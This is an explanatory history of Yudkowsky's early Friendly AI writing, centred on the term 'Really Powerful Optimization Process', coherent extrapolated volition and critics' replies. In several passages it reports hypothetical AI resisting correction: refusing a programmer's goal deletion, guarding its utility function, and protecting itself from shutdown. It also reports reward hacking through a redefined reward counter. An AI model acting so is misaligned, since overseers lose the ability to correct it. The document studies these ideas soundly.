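# Origins of the phrase "Really Powerful Optimization Process" in early Friendly AI writing

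## What was the Singularity Institute trying to build?

"Really Powerful Optimization Process" is an early name for a superintelligent AI, a machine far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher who was 24 at the time, offered it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a more accurate description than "Artificial Intelligence". The essay is about what such a machine should do if anyone managed to build one. The name makes little sense apart from the particular kind of machine he had in mind.

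### The Institute and its mailing list

Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By the Institute's own account, he founded it in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. "Singularity" meant the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence. A blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), quotes the Institute as expecting large consequences because technology is a product of intelligence, so the first smarter minds can make even smarter ones, and the effect snowballs. In an early notice from the Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky said the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to design and teach the "seed AI" that would become the first AI to surpass humans.

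The Institute was tiny for such a plan. In its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, executive director Tyler Emerson (2004) listed two confirmed members of the development team, including Yudkowsky, and sought donors to match $10,000 in gifts toward a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The supporters of March and April included one person who gave $7,000 and three who gave $10 a month. Emerson also wrote that the Institute would not start a project this dangerous until it had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. He said the design for the AI was close to complete, but the theory needed for the proof still required a lot of work.

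The Institute's supporters and critics argued on SL4, an email list with a wiki attached. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and said it preferred advanced topics to the basics. He put the 2004 essay on the SL4 wiki under its first title, "Collective Volition". Readers there already knew the vocabulary, which may be why he left some of it undefined. He also expected them to enjoy the subject too much, so anyone who wanted to speculate on the list about the world his proposal would produce had to donate to the Institute first, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass good until the Singularity.

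### Friendly AI and its three problems

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly", with a capital F, for a benevolent AI. By 2004, "Friendly AI" meant both the machine and the theory of how to build it. Whether an AI is Friendly depends on its effect on humanity, not on how pleasant it seems, and that effect has to stay good while the AI changes itself.

A seed AI is a program that can understand and rewrite its own code. Each rewrite that makes it a better programmer can make the next rewrite better. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and the Institute expected it to take the program well past human ability.

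A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. To compare actions, a program with a utility function multiplies each outcome's number by the outcome's probability under that action and adds up the products. The total is the action's "expected utility", and the program takes the action with the highest one. Yudkowsky noted that a self-modifying program with a constant utility function would not let anyone tamper with that function. He did not explain why, but a program with a different function would bring about different outcomes, which would score worse by the present function.

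He divided the work into three problems. One was to keep the AI's goal, which he called an "abstract invariant", the same while the program rewrote everything around it. He thought this was relatively straightforward in theory. Another was to choose something good for the AI to do, which he considered harder. He thought the hardest problem was to design a framework for the invariant that would not automatically wipe out the human species.

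A programmer can choose a good goal and still fail at the hard part, which is giving the AI that goal. Suppose she wants people to be happy, and trains an AI to make humans smile. The AI may end up with a utility function that tiny smiley faces would satisfy, and cover the solar system with them. Or suppose users press a reward button whenever the AI pleases them. The AI may fill the solar system with ever-larger digital records of total reward. In both cases the AI keeps its goal perfectly, but that goal isn't the one the programmer thought she had written.

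Yudkowsky thought it would be much easier to build an AI that wiped out humanity than to build a Friendly one. It would be enough to combine components that work, without necessarily knowing why they work, until the system started to improve itself. Directed evolution of programs would also be enough, since it doesn't hold a target fixed. Faster computers help with this kind of blind search, but he thought they did nothing for Friendly AI.

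Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" deals almost entirely with choosing something good for the AI to do. He knew this was the part people like to argue about, and compared it to explaining why you want to fly to London rather than explaining a Boeing 747.

### Fred and the diamond

An obvious way to choose is to write down some moral principles. Yudkowsky thought this hopeless and used a utility function to show why. Imagine that everything humans care about adds up as U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …, with a term for each of hundreds of human drives. Ten commandments might, with luck, give an AI rough copies of the first ten terms, V₁ to V₁₀. The copies would be inexact. Worse, everything from U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ would count for nothing, and the AI would sacrifice it whenever that raised the score on the ten. It might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. (He granted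 that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, so even this picture flatters the method.)

Yudkowsky proposed to take the answer from people themselves, but people ask for the wrong things. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses A and asks for it, but the diamond is in B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this his *volition*. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him.

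The difference can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose a diamond has a utility of 1 and an empty box 0, and Fred is 80 percent sure that the diamond is in box A. He assigns box A an expected utility of 0.8 and box B 0.2, so he asks for A. Once he learns that the diamond is in box B, the expected utilities become 0 and 1, and he asks for B. His utilities for the outcomes haven't changed, so his decision differed from his volition only because of a false belief.

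Finding Fred's volition means predicting what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky called this extrapolation. With the boxes it is so easy that nobody notices doing it. It is much harder to predict what code Fred would want a Friendly AI to have if he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education before he could answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he became. Yudkowsky called this gap "distance". It is short if today's Fred would readily agree with the result once someone explained it, and long if he would find it incomprehensible. Some of his wishes still apply to things he has never heard of, so he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips even if he did not know what a paperclip was.

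Yudkowsky did not recommend that people treat each other this way, because humans extrapolate badly and like to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should not press further. He thought a wish-granting genie needed different precautions, because a genie that warns Fred and then carries out a fatal wish anyway has not helped him much.

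### From Fred to humanity

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same operation to everybody. It is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Each condition corrects a different fault. Knowing more helps someone who picks the wrong box because he doesn't know which one holds the diamond. Thinking faster helps someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would see a simpler way after another week's thought. Being more the people we wish we were addresses conflicts within a person. Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but tells everyone it is because Steve hurts people. With the hatred reduced, Fred would be horrified at the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition. The last condition is there because people form their views in company,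 and a forecast of how Fred would develop alone in a padded cell would describe a different person.

Coherence is agreement among the extrapolated volitions. It rises with the number of people who agree and with how strong and settled their wishes are, and it falls with opposition. A strong, consistent preference of 10 percent of humanity might offset a weak and self-contradictory preference of 60 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than making some specific thing happen. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, the forum he founded in 2009, he warned that the word does not imply that anyone's extrapolated volition will turn out coherent, only that the AI should act solely on the parts that are and keep options open elsewhere.

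He expected a fair amount of agreement because he thought many quarrels rest on mistakes of fact or on impulses people would rather not have. This was a guess about psychology, and he offered little support for it beyond the idea that the wishes of a Gandhi or a Martin Luther King add up with other people's, while mutual hatreds cancel out. He acknowledged that humanity might not want anything coherent. In that case, the attempt had to fail visibly and safely, without the programmers forcing an answer.

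All this requires an initial piece of software, which Yudkowsky called the initial dynamic. The programmers write it, and it works out what humanity wants and may then rewrite or replace itself. The programmers do not have to be right about morality, as long as the initial dynamic is good enough to determine what code humanity would want them to run. The answer might be a different AI, a constitution, or no AI at all.

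That possibility of replacement is also why he would extrapolate everyone together instead of giving each person an AI that grants individual wishes. A collective procedure could hand power over to individuals, but separate individual procedures could never rewrite the rules for how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. He also considered a further safeguard, a "Last Judge", who would be a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no.

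He was still changing his mind as he wrote. Two days later, he decided that his rules about how much agreement an action needs might not belong in the initial dynamic, because they could make a poor first version too hard to replace. He left both the old rules and the correction in the text.

Readers on SL4 had trouble seeing how the AI related to the volition. Michael Roy Ames, for example, thought the volition was data that the AI consults. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, answered on 12 June that the AI "is an optimization process that defines itself as an approximation to collective volition". An AI that treated human wishes as an external target could take the shortcut of altering people until their wishes were easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky's AI would instead treat its own decision-making as an estimate of what extrapolated humanity would decide. He admitted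 he was not sure how to define this formally.

### What an optimization process is

Yudkowsky never defines "optimization process" in the 2004 essay, but he used the term to mean any physical process that steers the future into a small set of the possible outcomes. A human planner does this by picturing results and choosing actions. Very few of the ways an afternoon can go end with a person holding a banana that hung out of reach, yet someone who wants the banana gets to one of them. Natural selection also reaches rare outcomes again and again, without foresight. Nearly every way of arranging the matter in a bird gives something that cannot fly. But animals whose inherited variations help them survive and breed leave more descendants, and after enough generations there are wings. Yudkowsky did not think these were the only kinds of optimization process. In a later essay, *My Naturalistic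 Awakening*, he recalls a story he was writing about one that neither thinks nor evolves.

By this definition, the AI that the Institute hoped to build is also an optimization process, and a very strong one. In an announcement of the essay that the Foresight Institute published, Yudkowsky called this AI a "recursively self-improving optimization process". He still used "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence" in the essay, but near the top he included a "Misleading terminology alert" saying that "it would be more accurate to call it a Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process." He didn't explain there why he thought the ordinary words were misleading.

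## What does the 2004 document mean by a "Really Powerful Optimization Process"?

In the surviving PDF of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky used the capitalised phrase seven times, twice in the body of the essay and five times in his answers to readers' questions at the end, but never defined it. He also wrote "optimization process" in lower case five times. Elsewhere he used the ordinary names, including "FAI" for Friendly AI, so readers have to infer what the new phrase meant from the places where he chose it.

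### A correction to a name

Yudkowsky kept "Friendly" in the name he proposed in the terminology alert, so he objected to the other words. *Really powerful optimization process*, a later LessWrong Wiki entry, says that "artificial intelligence" can have anthropomorphic connotations, a reason he did not give in the alert.

A few paragraphs later he imagined a project that sets "a superintelligence in motion" and said this would be pointless without "a nice task for that optimization process to carry out." Here he uses the two terms as synonyms, and somebody else supplies the task. But when he listed what humanity might choose to write once it had the chance, he put "superintelligence, optimization process, legislative procedure, god, or constitution" as if they were alternatives, so "optimization process" was his preferred description but not yet a technical term.

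In the most informative lower-case use, Yudkowsky describes a mistake he made at sixteen about how morality works. It led him to think that to get a Friendly AI he only had to build "a really powerful self-improving optimization process and wave it cheerily on its way." He didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty.

He was describing an old belief in his 2004 vocabulary, so this doesn't show that he had the phrase at sixteen, some eight years earlier. On the same page, he admitted describing another early idea the same way, about utility functions that resist tampering, and wrote, "I didn't use those words." He knew the mathematics then but not the standard names, so he made up his own.

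The passage shows that in 2004 Yudkowsky used the phrase to mean great power and self-improvement. It did not imply that the result would be good, which is why the alert puts "Friendly" in front of it. The AI that covers the solar system with smiley faces would also be a really powerful optimization process, although he never applied the phrase to it.

### "Not a god"

In two of the capitalised uses, Yudkowsky flatly denied that the system is a god. The denial in the body of the document closes a passage about keeping humanity in charge of its own destiny. He counted it an advantage of his proposal that people never hand their future to "an external god", even a humane one, though he preferred such a god to extinction and kept "Applied Theology" as a fallback. He then added, "And no, a Really Powerful Optimization Process is not a god."

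He repeated the denial when readers asked where the system would get "this kind of power", adding that a Really Powerful Optimization Process "could tear apart a god like tinfoil" and that this was the reason for extreme caution. To explain the source of the power, he only pointed readers to the Institute's introduction to the Singularity and his paper on general intelligence.

Denying that the system is a god is consistent with saying it could destroy one, if "god" means something people ought to obey, however strong it is. When Philip Sutton asked what would happen if someone disagreed with the system, Yudkowsky answered that it has no moral authority "unless one is foolish enough to regard it as a god." He felt no duty to make his opinions agree with it. He wanted something that would "shut up and help," unlike imaginary gods, which argue with people and demand allegiance.

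He had another reason not to be in awe of it, which was his guess that humanity would want the system to satisfice, meaning to accept an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. It would give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to people. A solution like that, fitted to a statistical picture of everybody, might not match the best judgment of any single person. An optimization process can satisfice without contradiction if it only has to steer the future into a small set of acceptable outcomes.

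"Not a god" is weaker as a description of the machine. Yudkowsky speculated that humanity's volition might choose a few "universal background rules" that would work like laws of nature. His example of a current rule is that people age, weaken and die, and he said he would prefer the opposite. Most people would call something that could end ageing a god. He wanted the rules to be few, and simple enough for people to learn and use, but that is a wish about how the system should behave. Someone could also build a Really Powerful Optimization Process that demanded worship. So "not a god" is guidance on how to regard the system he wanted to build, and it doesn't follow from what an optimization process is.

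### A process that has to ask

Yudkowsky conceded in the essay that if 80 percent of extrapolated humanity formed one coherent bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. Christian Rovner, one of the Institute's volunteers, worried that nothing in the procedure ruled this out. Yudkowsky attributed this worry to a belief that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks, and asked how "a Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" was supposed to know what counts as an inalienable right. It would have to ask people, because human minds are the only place it could find the perception of that right. If most of extrapolated humanity did not share the perception, the majority might win.

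The Institute had described its machine differently that same month. In an interview extract that Emerson included in the May 2004 bulletin, Yudkowsky said a Friendly AI could improve to or beyond the level of a moral philosopher or Martin Luther King. This describes a moral being that might see a right everybody else had missed. In the essay, moral growth happens mainly in the people whose development the system extrapolates. The bulletin never uses the phrase "optimization process".

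Rovner did not see how the conclusion followed, and he had a point. Suppose that human brains are the only place to find out about rights. The programmers would then know where to look, but not how to combine what they find. A machine can read the minds of the 20 percent as easily as the rest, and it could give each person a veto over what happens to them, which is close to what Rovner wanted. Yudkowsky needed separate arguments against such a veto. He argued that a collective procedure can later hand power to individuals, but that the reverse is impossible. He also expected that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would put a Bill of Rights into whatever replaced his initial dynamic.

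The phrase helps with only one step of this. Readers who picture a process rather than a wise mind are more likely to ask where it gets its information, and less likely to assume that it will simply recognise a right. But the name doesn't rule out a moral truth that a powerful reasoner could find on its own. Yudkowsky thought a self-evident chain of moral logic was unlikely to exist. If one did, he expected the system to find it by extrapolating people who would accept it.

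### What it could predict

The two remaining capitalised uses are about forecasting. Readers often asked whether the system could model people without making simulations so detailed that they became people. Yudkowsky replied, in part, by limiting the forecasts to "abstract properties of the outcome" that a Really Powerful Optimization Process could predict with reasonably high confidence. Quantum events rule out a perfect forecast of a person, however much computing power there is. But the system might be 99 percent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 percent of the population agreeing on some proposal, which he thought might be enough to act on.

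A crowd can be easier to predict than its members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster knows only that each person has an 80 percent chance of agreeing. A bet that Fred will agree then has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. But if six billion people decide independently, the share who agree will almost certainly be within about a thousandth of a percentage point of 80 percent. Real forecasting errors aren't independent, since a wrong theory of human nature skews the forecast for everybody. This may be why Yudkowsky's margin was so much wider.

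The lower-case uses in his answer to Question 10 also show that "really powerful" did not mean all-knowing. There, "the optimization process" extrapolates a population rather than one individual, and it works out a range of possibilities because there may be no definite answer. He was less sure where the limits were. He wrote that such a process could perhaps predict that in five years you will walk into a barbershop in Spokane. He called this impossible, then wondered whether he had missed "the obvious creative shortcut."

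### The words in use on SL4

The term "optimization process" was already in use on the SL4 mailing list when the essay was new. In a chat that reached the list by 27 May 2004, Yudkowsky told a correspondent named James that humans "aren't mathematically well-specified", so nobody can simply copy their goals into a machine. He was approaching this problem in two ways. The AI's fixed goal would refer to whatever is inside people's heads, without the programmers having to spell it out. "The optimization process" would also stop extrapolating where the chaos grew too great, and wait for humans to grow up.

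A list member called Metaqualia rewrote the chat line by line in plainer English. The line about the optimization process became an instruction to make sure "the AI" doesn't second-guess us when things get too complex. The rewrite kept everything that mattered to the argument. Yudkowsky had also said "AI" elsewhere in the conversation.

In an exchange on 12 June, Michael Roy Ames and Yudkowsky disagreed about what the optimization process was. Ames put the term in quotation marks and used it for something that finds a route to the future people want and is separate from the volition. Yudkowsky rejected that separation, and added that what humankind would *want* is only a special case of what it would decide.

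His reason comes from the mathematics of expected utility, which deduces what people want from their decisions. If someone's choices meet certain conditions of consistency, they can be summarised by assigning a number to each outcome. There may be no such numbers for inconsistent choices. For example, if Fred takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, then tea would have to score higher than itself. Yudkowsky told Ames that humans are not expected-utility maximisers, so a machine that looked for a human utility function to copy might be looking for something that doesn't exist.

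An optimization process in this sense does not need a fixed utility function. Yudkowsky even ruled out a constant utility function of "Do what extrapolated humankind would decide." This goes further than the essay's introduction, where someone gives the process a nice task. In the June message, the estimate of humanity's decisions replaces the task and also governs changes to the AI's own code.

Others on the list adopted the language of optimization but kept older ways of describing AI. On 1 October 2004, Michael Wilson wrote of "generic optimisers" and of an AGI (artificial general intelligence) in the same paragraph. Replying to a remark by Yudkowsky about fleeing from a hostile AI, he still described the machine as having wants, explaining that the paperclip optimiser "does not want to compete with a wingnut optimiser."

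By January 2005, Yudkowsky was using the word in a mathematical programme. *Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky, 2005) defined Friendliness as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys." He had replaced "really powerful" with "recursively self-improving," the mechanism that was supposed to produce the power. He wanted engineers to have a model of the machine that assigned nearly all probability to Friendly outcomes, and the machine to verify its own code against that model.

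He used AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that acts to maximise a reward signal, to show why a proof alone would not be enough. A self-improving version that provably keeps the goal "maximize reward channel" could redefine the reward channel as a counter inside itself instead of the green button its makers press, and the theorem would still hold but be useless.

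Yudkowsky split the work into four problems. The first is to specify a class of goals that a self-improving optimizer can provably keep, and the second is to design an optimizer that proves it keeps one of them. The third is to find a reliable way to translate a human intention, such as "implement the collective volition of humankind", into a goal of that class. The fourth is to "intend something good", and most of the 2004 essay is about this problem.

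### Does a new name bring it any closer to us?

Samantha Atkins, another reader, objected that even if Yudkowsky called the AI something like "optimizing processes", it would still be a solution from outside humanity, an "alien 'gift'" that fixes what people cannot. She asked why humanity should not recursively improve itself instead.

Yudkowsky answered that the system would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up" and need not last forever. As for the solution coming from outside, he told her to assign the moral responsibility for it to the Singularity Institute and its donors, who are human and intended that things get fixed. He would therefore call it humanity solving its own problems, "if on a highly abstract level."

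This is a weak reply. If a few engineers build a machine that feeds a village, then humans have fed the village, but the villagers still don't know how to farm. Atkins asked who would become capable, and Yudkowsky answered with who would get the credit. His reply is also hard to reconcile with his view that the programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else, since it treats the intentions of a handful of people as everybody's. He also admitted that there may be no human who intended the system's specific choices.

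The Institute had an answer to why humans shouldn't improve themselves first, though it wasn't in the reply. In the May bulletin, Emerson reprinted the Institute's judgment that a small organisation can do more to advance AI than to advance neuroelectronics, and that AI will probably arrive before brain–computer interfaces. Yudkowsky also believed that faster computers kept making it easier to build a careless AI. If both claims are right, there is no time for Atkins's alternative. She could accept this argument about speed and still say that the help comes from outside.

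His message to Ames makes a better defence, that if the AI's decisions are an estimate of humanity's own, it isn't a separate party doing things to us. In the essay, he expected direct voting to take over once people's decisions matched their volitions. But until then, the AI acts in people's name based on what they would say, and most of them can't check whether the estimate is right.

One SL4 message, *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, expresses the same discomfort. It suggests running the extrapolation repeatedly until successive versions roughly agree. Its writer liked this because it would involve living people in deciding their fate, rather than "placing the power in the hands of some computational process". Atkins was right about the name itself, and Yudkowsky did not try to defend it.

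### Hibbard's two machines

Another critic, the University of Wisconsin scientist Bill Hibbard, thought the new name meant a new machine. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he shortened the phrase to "RPOP" and understood the Institute to be replacing its superintelligence with a non-sentient RPOP, which would calculate a final collective volition and then pass it on to a superintelligence as its values. But the two names in the terminology alert refer to the same machine, and according to the June message to Ames, the volition is not data for a separate system to use.

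Hibbard also thought that the Institute expected to do without reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He objected that human brains and natural selection both depend heavily on it, so an intelligence without it would be inefficient or even impossible. The phrase does not rule out learning from rewards, and Yudkowsky listed "reinforcement criteria" and training games among the choices the programmers would have to make. Part of the objection still holds, because the system needs some values while it is working out what humanity wants. Yudkowsky's young AI was to stop and call a programmer when it was unsure, but this safeguard does not explain what would guide its learning.

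Hibbard made a related complaint that Yudkowsky's bad AI seemed unable to tell people from drawings of smiley faces, while his good one could apparently hear humanity scream. But the AI in the example could know the difference and have no reason to care. In the May chat, Yudkowsky had explained that a young AI might produce smiles by making people happy, and that after enough self-improvement, an AI with the same goal would value a tiny smiley face just as highly.

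Hibbard thought extrapolation belonged in a theory of intelligence anyway, since any intelligent system predicts the future. He was right that an RPOP would have to predict well. But predicting that Fred will pick the empty box is different from working out which box he would pick if he knew where the diamond was, and a system that is good at prediction would still need a reason to do the second.

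Hibbard's stronger objection was about what happens if the plan fails. He doubted that the volitions would converge "no matter how powerful the RPOP is", because a prediction covers many possible futures. Yudkowsky had allowed for this by having the system act only where the possible futures agreed. If the first definition of humanity's wishes produced nothing coherent, he would allow the programmers about three tries. But Hibbard pointed out that an RPOP which shuts itself down does nothing to stop other people from building a dangerous AI, and the essay's only answer to that is to try again.

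Hibbard also objected to the planned proof. Under Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and Hibbard thought a machine tied to such a system would probably be less capable than humans. The theorem doesn't imply that the property the Institute cared about is unprovable. In his January message, Yudkowsky had already suggested a conditional proof that the optimizer is stable if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent. But he had not published any proof, so Hibbard could criticise only the plan.

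### Dating the wording

The PDF that people read today carries the Institute's later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so it is a later edition, typeset after the name change. It uses "coherent extrapolated volition" almost everywhere, but one section still discusses why anyone would extrapolate "a collective volition", and several links still point to the SL4 wiki.

The questions and answers also look newer than the body. In the last of them, Yudkowsky added points that he did not think he had "emphasized clearly enough in the body of the text". Five of the seven capitalised uses are in this part, so he seems to have used the phrase mostly when answering readers. Atkins's question suggests that she, at least, had already seen the relabelling when she wrote.

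Other texts narrow down when the phrase came into use. The term "optimization process" appears in the May chat. In the Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory*, from June 2004, Yudkowsky announced "Collective Volition" and described the AI as an "ultrapowerful superintelligent recursively self-improving optimization process". This is close in meaning to the alert, though he kept "superintelligent" as an adjective. The full phrase was in use by December 2005, when Hibbard spelled it out beside the abbreviation.

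Hibbard also quoted section headings that nearly match those in the PDF, so the essay had much of its present structure by then. He had "initial dynamics" where the PDF now has "initial dynamic", and "human nature" where it has "humane nature". These differences could be earlier wording or copying errors. The Foresight announcement makes it likely that the alert was there from the start, but its exact wording could be later than May 2004.

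## How did the Institute describe Friendly AI before 2004?

Three years before the terminology alert, Yudkowsky was willing to call the machine a mind. In the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI*, his near-book-length design of June 2001, he described the goal of the AI field as understanding intelligence and creating "a human-equivalent or transhuman mind". The further question was whether this mind's actions would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile".

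He also used the pronouns "ve" and "vis" for the AI throughout, because he found that "it" made long sentences about AIs too ambiguous. As a side effect, the AI reads like a character.

He did already judge Friendliness by behaviour, so the AI did not need a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

### A mind with one goal

Yudkowsky introduced the idea of goals with the example of a thermostat that turns on the heat at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74, steering a house toward 73. A vast number of physical arrangements count as a house at 73 degrees, so the thermostat steers toward a region of possible states instead of a single one. He called this goal-oriented behaviour, which is close to what he later meant by an optimization process.

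Eliezer Yudkowsky based the theory of Friendly AI on minds that use what he called goal-oriented cognition. Such a mind has a picture of the world as it is and another of the world as it should be, and it chooses the actions that it predicts will lead from the first to the second.

The AI pursues a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal as a step toward another goal, as getting into the car is a step toward driving to work. A subgoal gets its value from whatever it leads to, and loses that value if the later goal loses its own. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a goal is worth 14.81 and an event has an 83 percent chance of leading to it, so the event is worth 12.29.

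Friendliness was to be the only supergoal. The AI would improve its own code because a better AI could do more good, and it would value an improvement only if it served Friendliness. Yudkowsky warned programmers against making self-improvement a goal in its own right just to get the AI to spend more time on it.

### Goals the AI could be wrong about

A program that protects its goals from tampering also protects any mistake in them. In 2001, Yudkowsky imagined an AI with three supergoals and a programmer who wants to delete the third. The AI refuses, because after the deletion it would pursue only two of the three things it now values.

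His solution was to have the AI treat its description of Friendliness as a best guess about something outside itself. He called this "external reference semantics" and compared three ways an AI might understand its task. It could try to satisfy whatever its concept of Friendliness happens to contain, but then it could replace the contents with something easier to satisfy. It could try to satisfy a fixed description, but then it would defend the description against its own makers. Or it could try to achieve what the description approximates, which would give it a reason to want a better description.

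The AI treats its uncertainty about the description of Friendliness as an ordinary probability. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 percent chance of being Friendly. This uncertainty usually doesn't change the AI's choice, because it lowers every option's score equally. It matters when an option would stop the AI from learning more about Friendliness, because the AI then couldn't find out where its description is wrong.

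The AI learns about Friendliness by treating what its programmers tell it as evidence. Yudkowsky used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. For example, an action the AI is considering might be Friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible cases and unFriendly in the other 10,000. The programmers call it unFriendly in 9,000 of the cases where it is, and by mistake in only 9 of the cases where it isn't. So if they call it unFriendly, they are right in 9,000 cases out of 9,009, and the AI's estimate of the probability that the action is unFriendly rises from 10 percent to 99.9 percent. It rises this much because the programmers would so rarely call a Friendly action unFriendly.

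The AI also gets its estimate of the programmers' reliability from the programmers. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular, but he thought the AI could check how reliable they were. If the programmers claim 99 percent confidence in each of a hundred statements and only 95 turn out to be true, the AI will start to read "99 percent" as 95 percent. A deliberate lie would do more damage, because an AI that caught its programmers lying about something basic would have reason to doubt everything they had taught it, including how to detect lies.

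He therefore wanted the AI to judge its own design by the programmers' intentions as well as their statements. Someone who means to type "friendly" and gets "frqendly" corrects the stray letter because it wasn't intended. The AI should treat a bug or a bit flipped by radiation the same way. If the programmers decided that the whole design had been a mistake, the AI should ideally agree and rewrite itself as they should have written it.

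As a last resort, the AI was to make the decision its programmers would make, or the one a "normative human", meaning someone free of errors in reasoning, would ask it to make. Yudkowsky preferred an idealised altruistic human to the actual programmers, because he thought the Singularity should be the product of humanity and not just of the people who built it. This approach was a precursor of coherent extrapolated volition, the 2004 proposal in which he replaced the single idealised human with the extrapolated wishes of everyone.

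### Agreement instead of control

Much of the 2001 book's advice to programmers concerns their attitude toward the AI. Yudkowsky noted that people don't perversely misread their own wishes the way a genie misreads the wishes it grants. Nobody who decides to cross a street, for example, mistakes the decision for a plan to pave it over. He wanted to reproduce in the AI whatever made the programmers want something, so that it would come to want the same thing. He called the result "unity of will" and hoped for "the solidity and reliability of a living, Friendly will".

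He believed that programmers who thought in terms of controlling the AI had already gone wrong. He advised them to try to become Friendly AIs themselves, as far as a human can, because their own decisions were the only ones they could watch from the inside. He realised that this sounded "a little mystical".

Safeguards were also meant to work with the AI's consent. Yudkowsky imagined asking a young AI to assess another AI that was new and untested. The young AI would probably recommend precautions, and if it judged its own code as fairly, it would recommend them for itself. It would then help its programmers set up a record of its thoughts that it could not later alter, so that they could see if it began to hide something.

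An AI can "consent" to a safeguard by weighing its small disadvantage if the AI stays Friendly against its large benefit if the AI doesn't, and accepting it when the total is positive. Yudkowsky often went further than this calculation required. He allowed the AI to record that it thought a human correction was wrong and that "I'm only going along with this because I'm young and unsure". He considered this normal thinking, not disobedience. He also wondered whether an AI "born as a nice person" would have the strength of character he believed he had gained by correcting his own errors.

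In 2001, Yudkowsky described a truly perfect Friendly AI as one whose philosophy people would be more inclined to trust than its programmers'. He presented this as an ideal and did not promise to build it. Even so, the description differs greatly from his 2004 essay, where he told Philip Sutton that the system has no moral authority. The 2001 AI seems much closer to the moral philosopher in the Institute's May 2004 bulletin.

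### The warnings against anthropomorphism

Yet the same book has a chapter of about thirty pages against anthropomorphism, which Yudkowsky called "the curse of futurists". His main example is a punch in the nose. A human who is punched gets angry and wants to hit back. A young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. With a little more experience of people, it might ask whether it needed punching every so often, and then ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it.

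To invent retaliation, the AI would have to work out that the attacker meant to hurt it, and that hitting back might change how people behave in the future. Humans retaliate by instinct, which they inherited because hitting back helped their ancestors. Such instincts have many parts that evolved together, and Yudkowsky argued that they would not simply appear in a computer program.

People often replied that retaliation is useful, so the AI would give itself the instinct to save time. He answered that saving time this way matters to humans because their neurons are slow, firing about 200 times a second. A processor that performs two billion steps a second can work out the reasons for retaliating each time it needs to. He guessed that an instinct would be at most about 1 percent faster. It would also trigger when retaliation damaged the AI's other goals, so the AI would have good reason not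 to install it.

He treated status in a similar way. In his example, four people want to be chief of a tribe. One admits that he wants the privileges, and another honestly promises to do about as well as anyone else. A third sincerely but wrongly believes he would do far better than the others, and the fourth makes the same claim but is lying. The third has the best chance, because he can make the biggest promises without being caught in a lie. Evolution therefore favours people who seek power and sincerely believe that they do it for others. An AI without this history has no more reason to slant its beliefs in its own favour than in favour of a tadpole. Nor would it resent a low position and plot to overthrow its masters, although an AI that went wrong might still try to exterminate humanity.

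Yudkowsky also denied that an AI needs pain to learn from failure. He imagined an AI alone in a room during a thunderstorm, with a camera, a microphone, a monitor, and a reason to want loud noises. It notices that flashes come before thunder and becomes 80 percent confident that flashes cause noise. If they do, it expects a flash to produce noise 95 percent of the time. It flashes its monitor, and nothing happens. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence falls to about 17 percent. After another silent flash, its confidence falls to 1 percent, and it gives up without frustration because trying again is no longer worth the small effort.

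These arguments show that some familiar fears rest on human psychology, but they don't show that a machine without human motives would be safe. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI with almost any goal, even building a 200-foot cheesecake, would cooperate with people only while those people had something it wanted or could hurt it. He also granted that power is usually useful to a Friendly AI. An AI that doesn't care about itself may still protect itself, because it can't build the cheesecake if somebody switches it off.

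The warnings were three years old when he proposed the new name, and until then he had used the word "mind" alongside them. In 2001 he objected that people mistook features of human minds for features of all minds. He did not object to calling an AI a mind until later. In the chapters on goals and anthropomorphism he used the word "optimization" once, in the ordinary engineering sense of making a program faster, for a possible change that would save a little time by making retaliation automatic.

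### Learning from the human brain

A year later, Yudkowsky also used the human mind as a guide to how an AI might work. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) was mainly about intelligence in general, not Friendliness. It divided a mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

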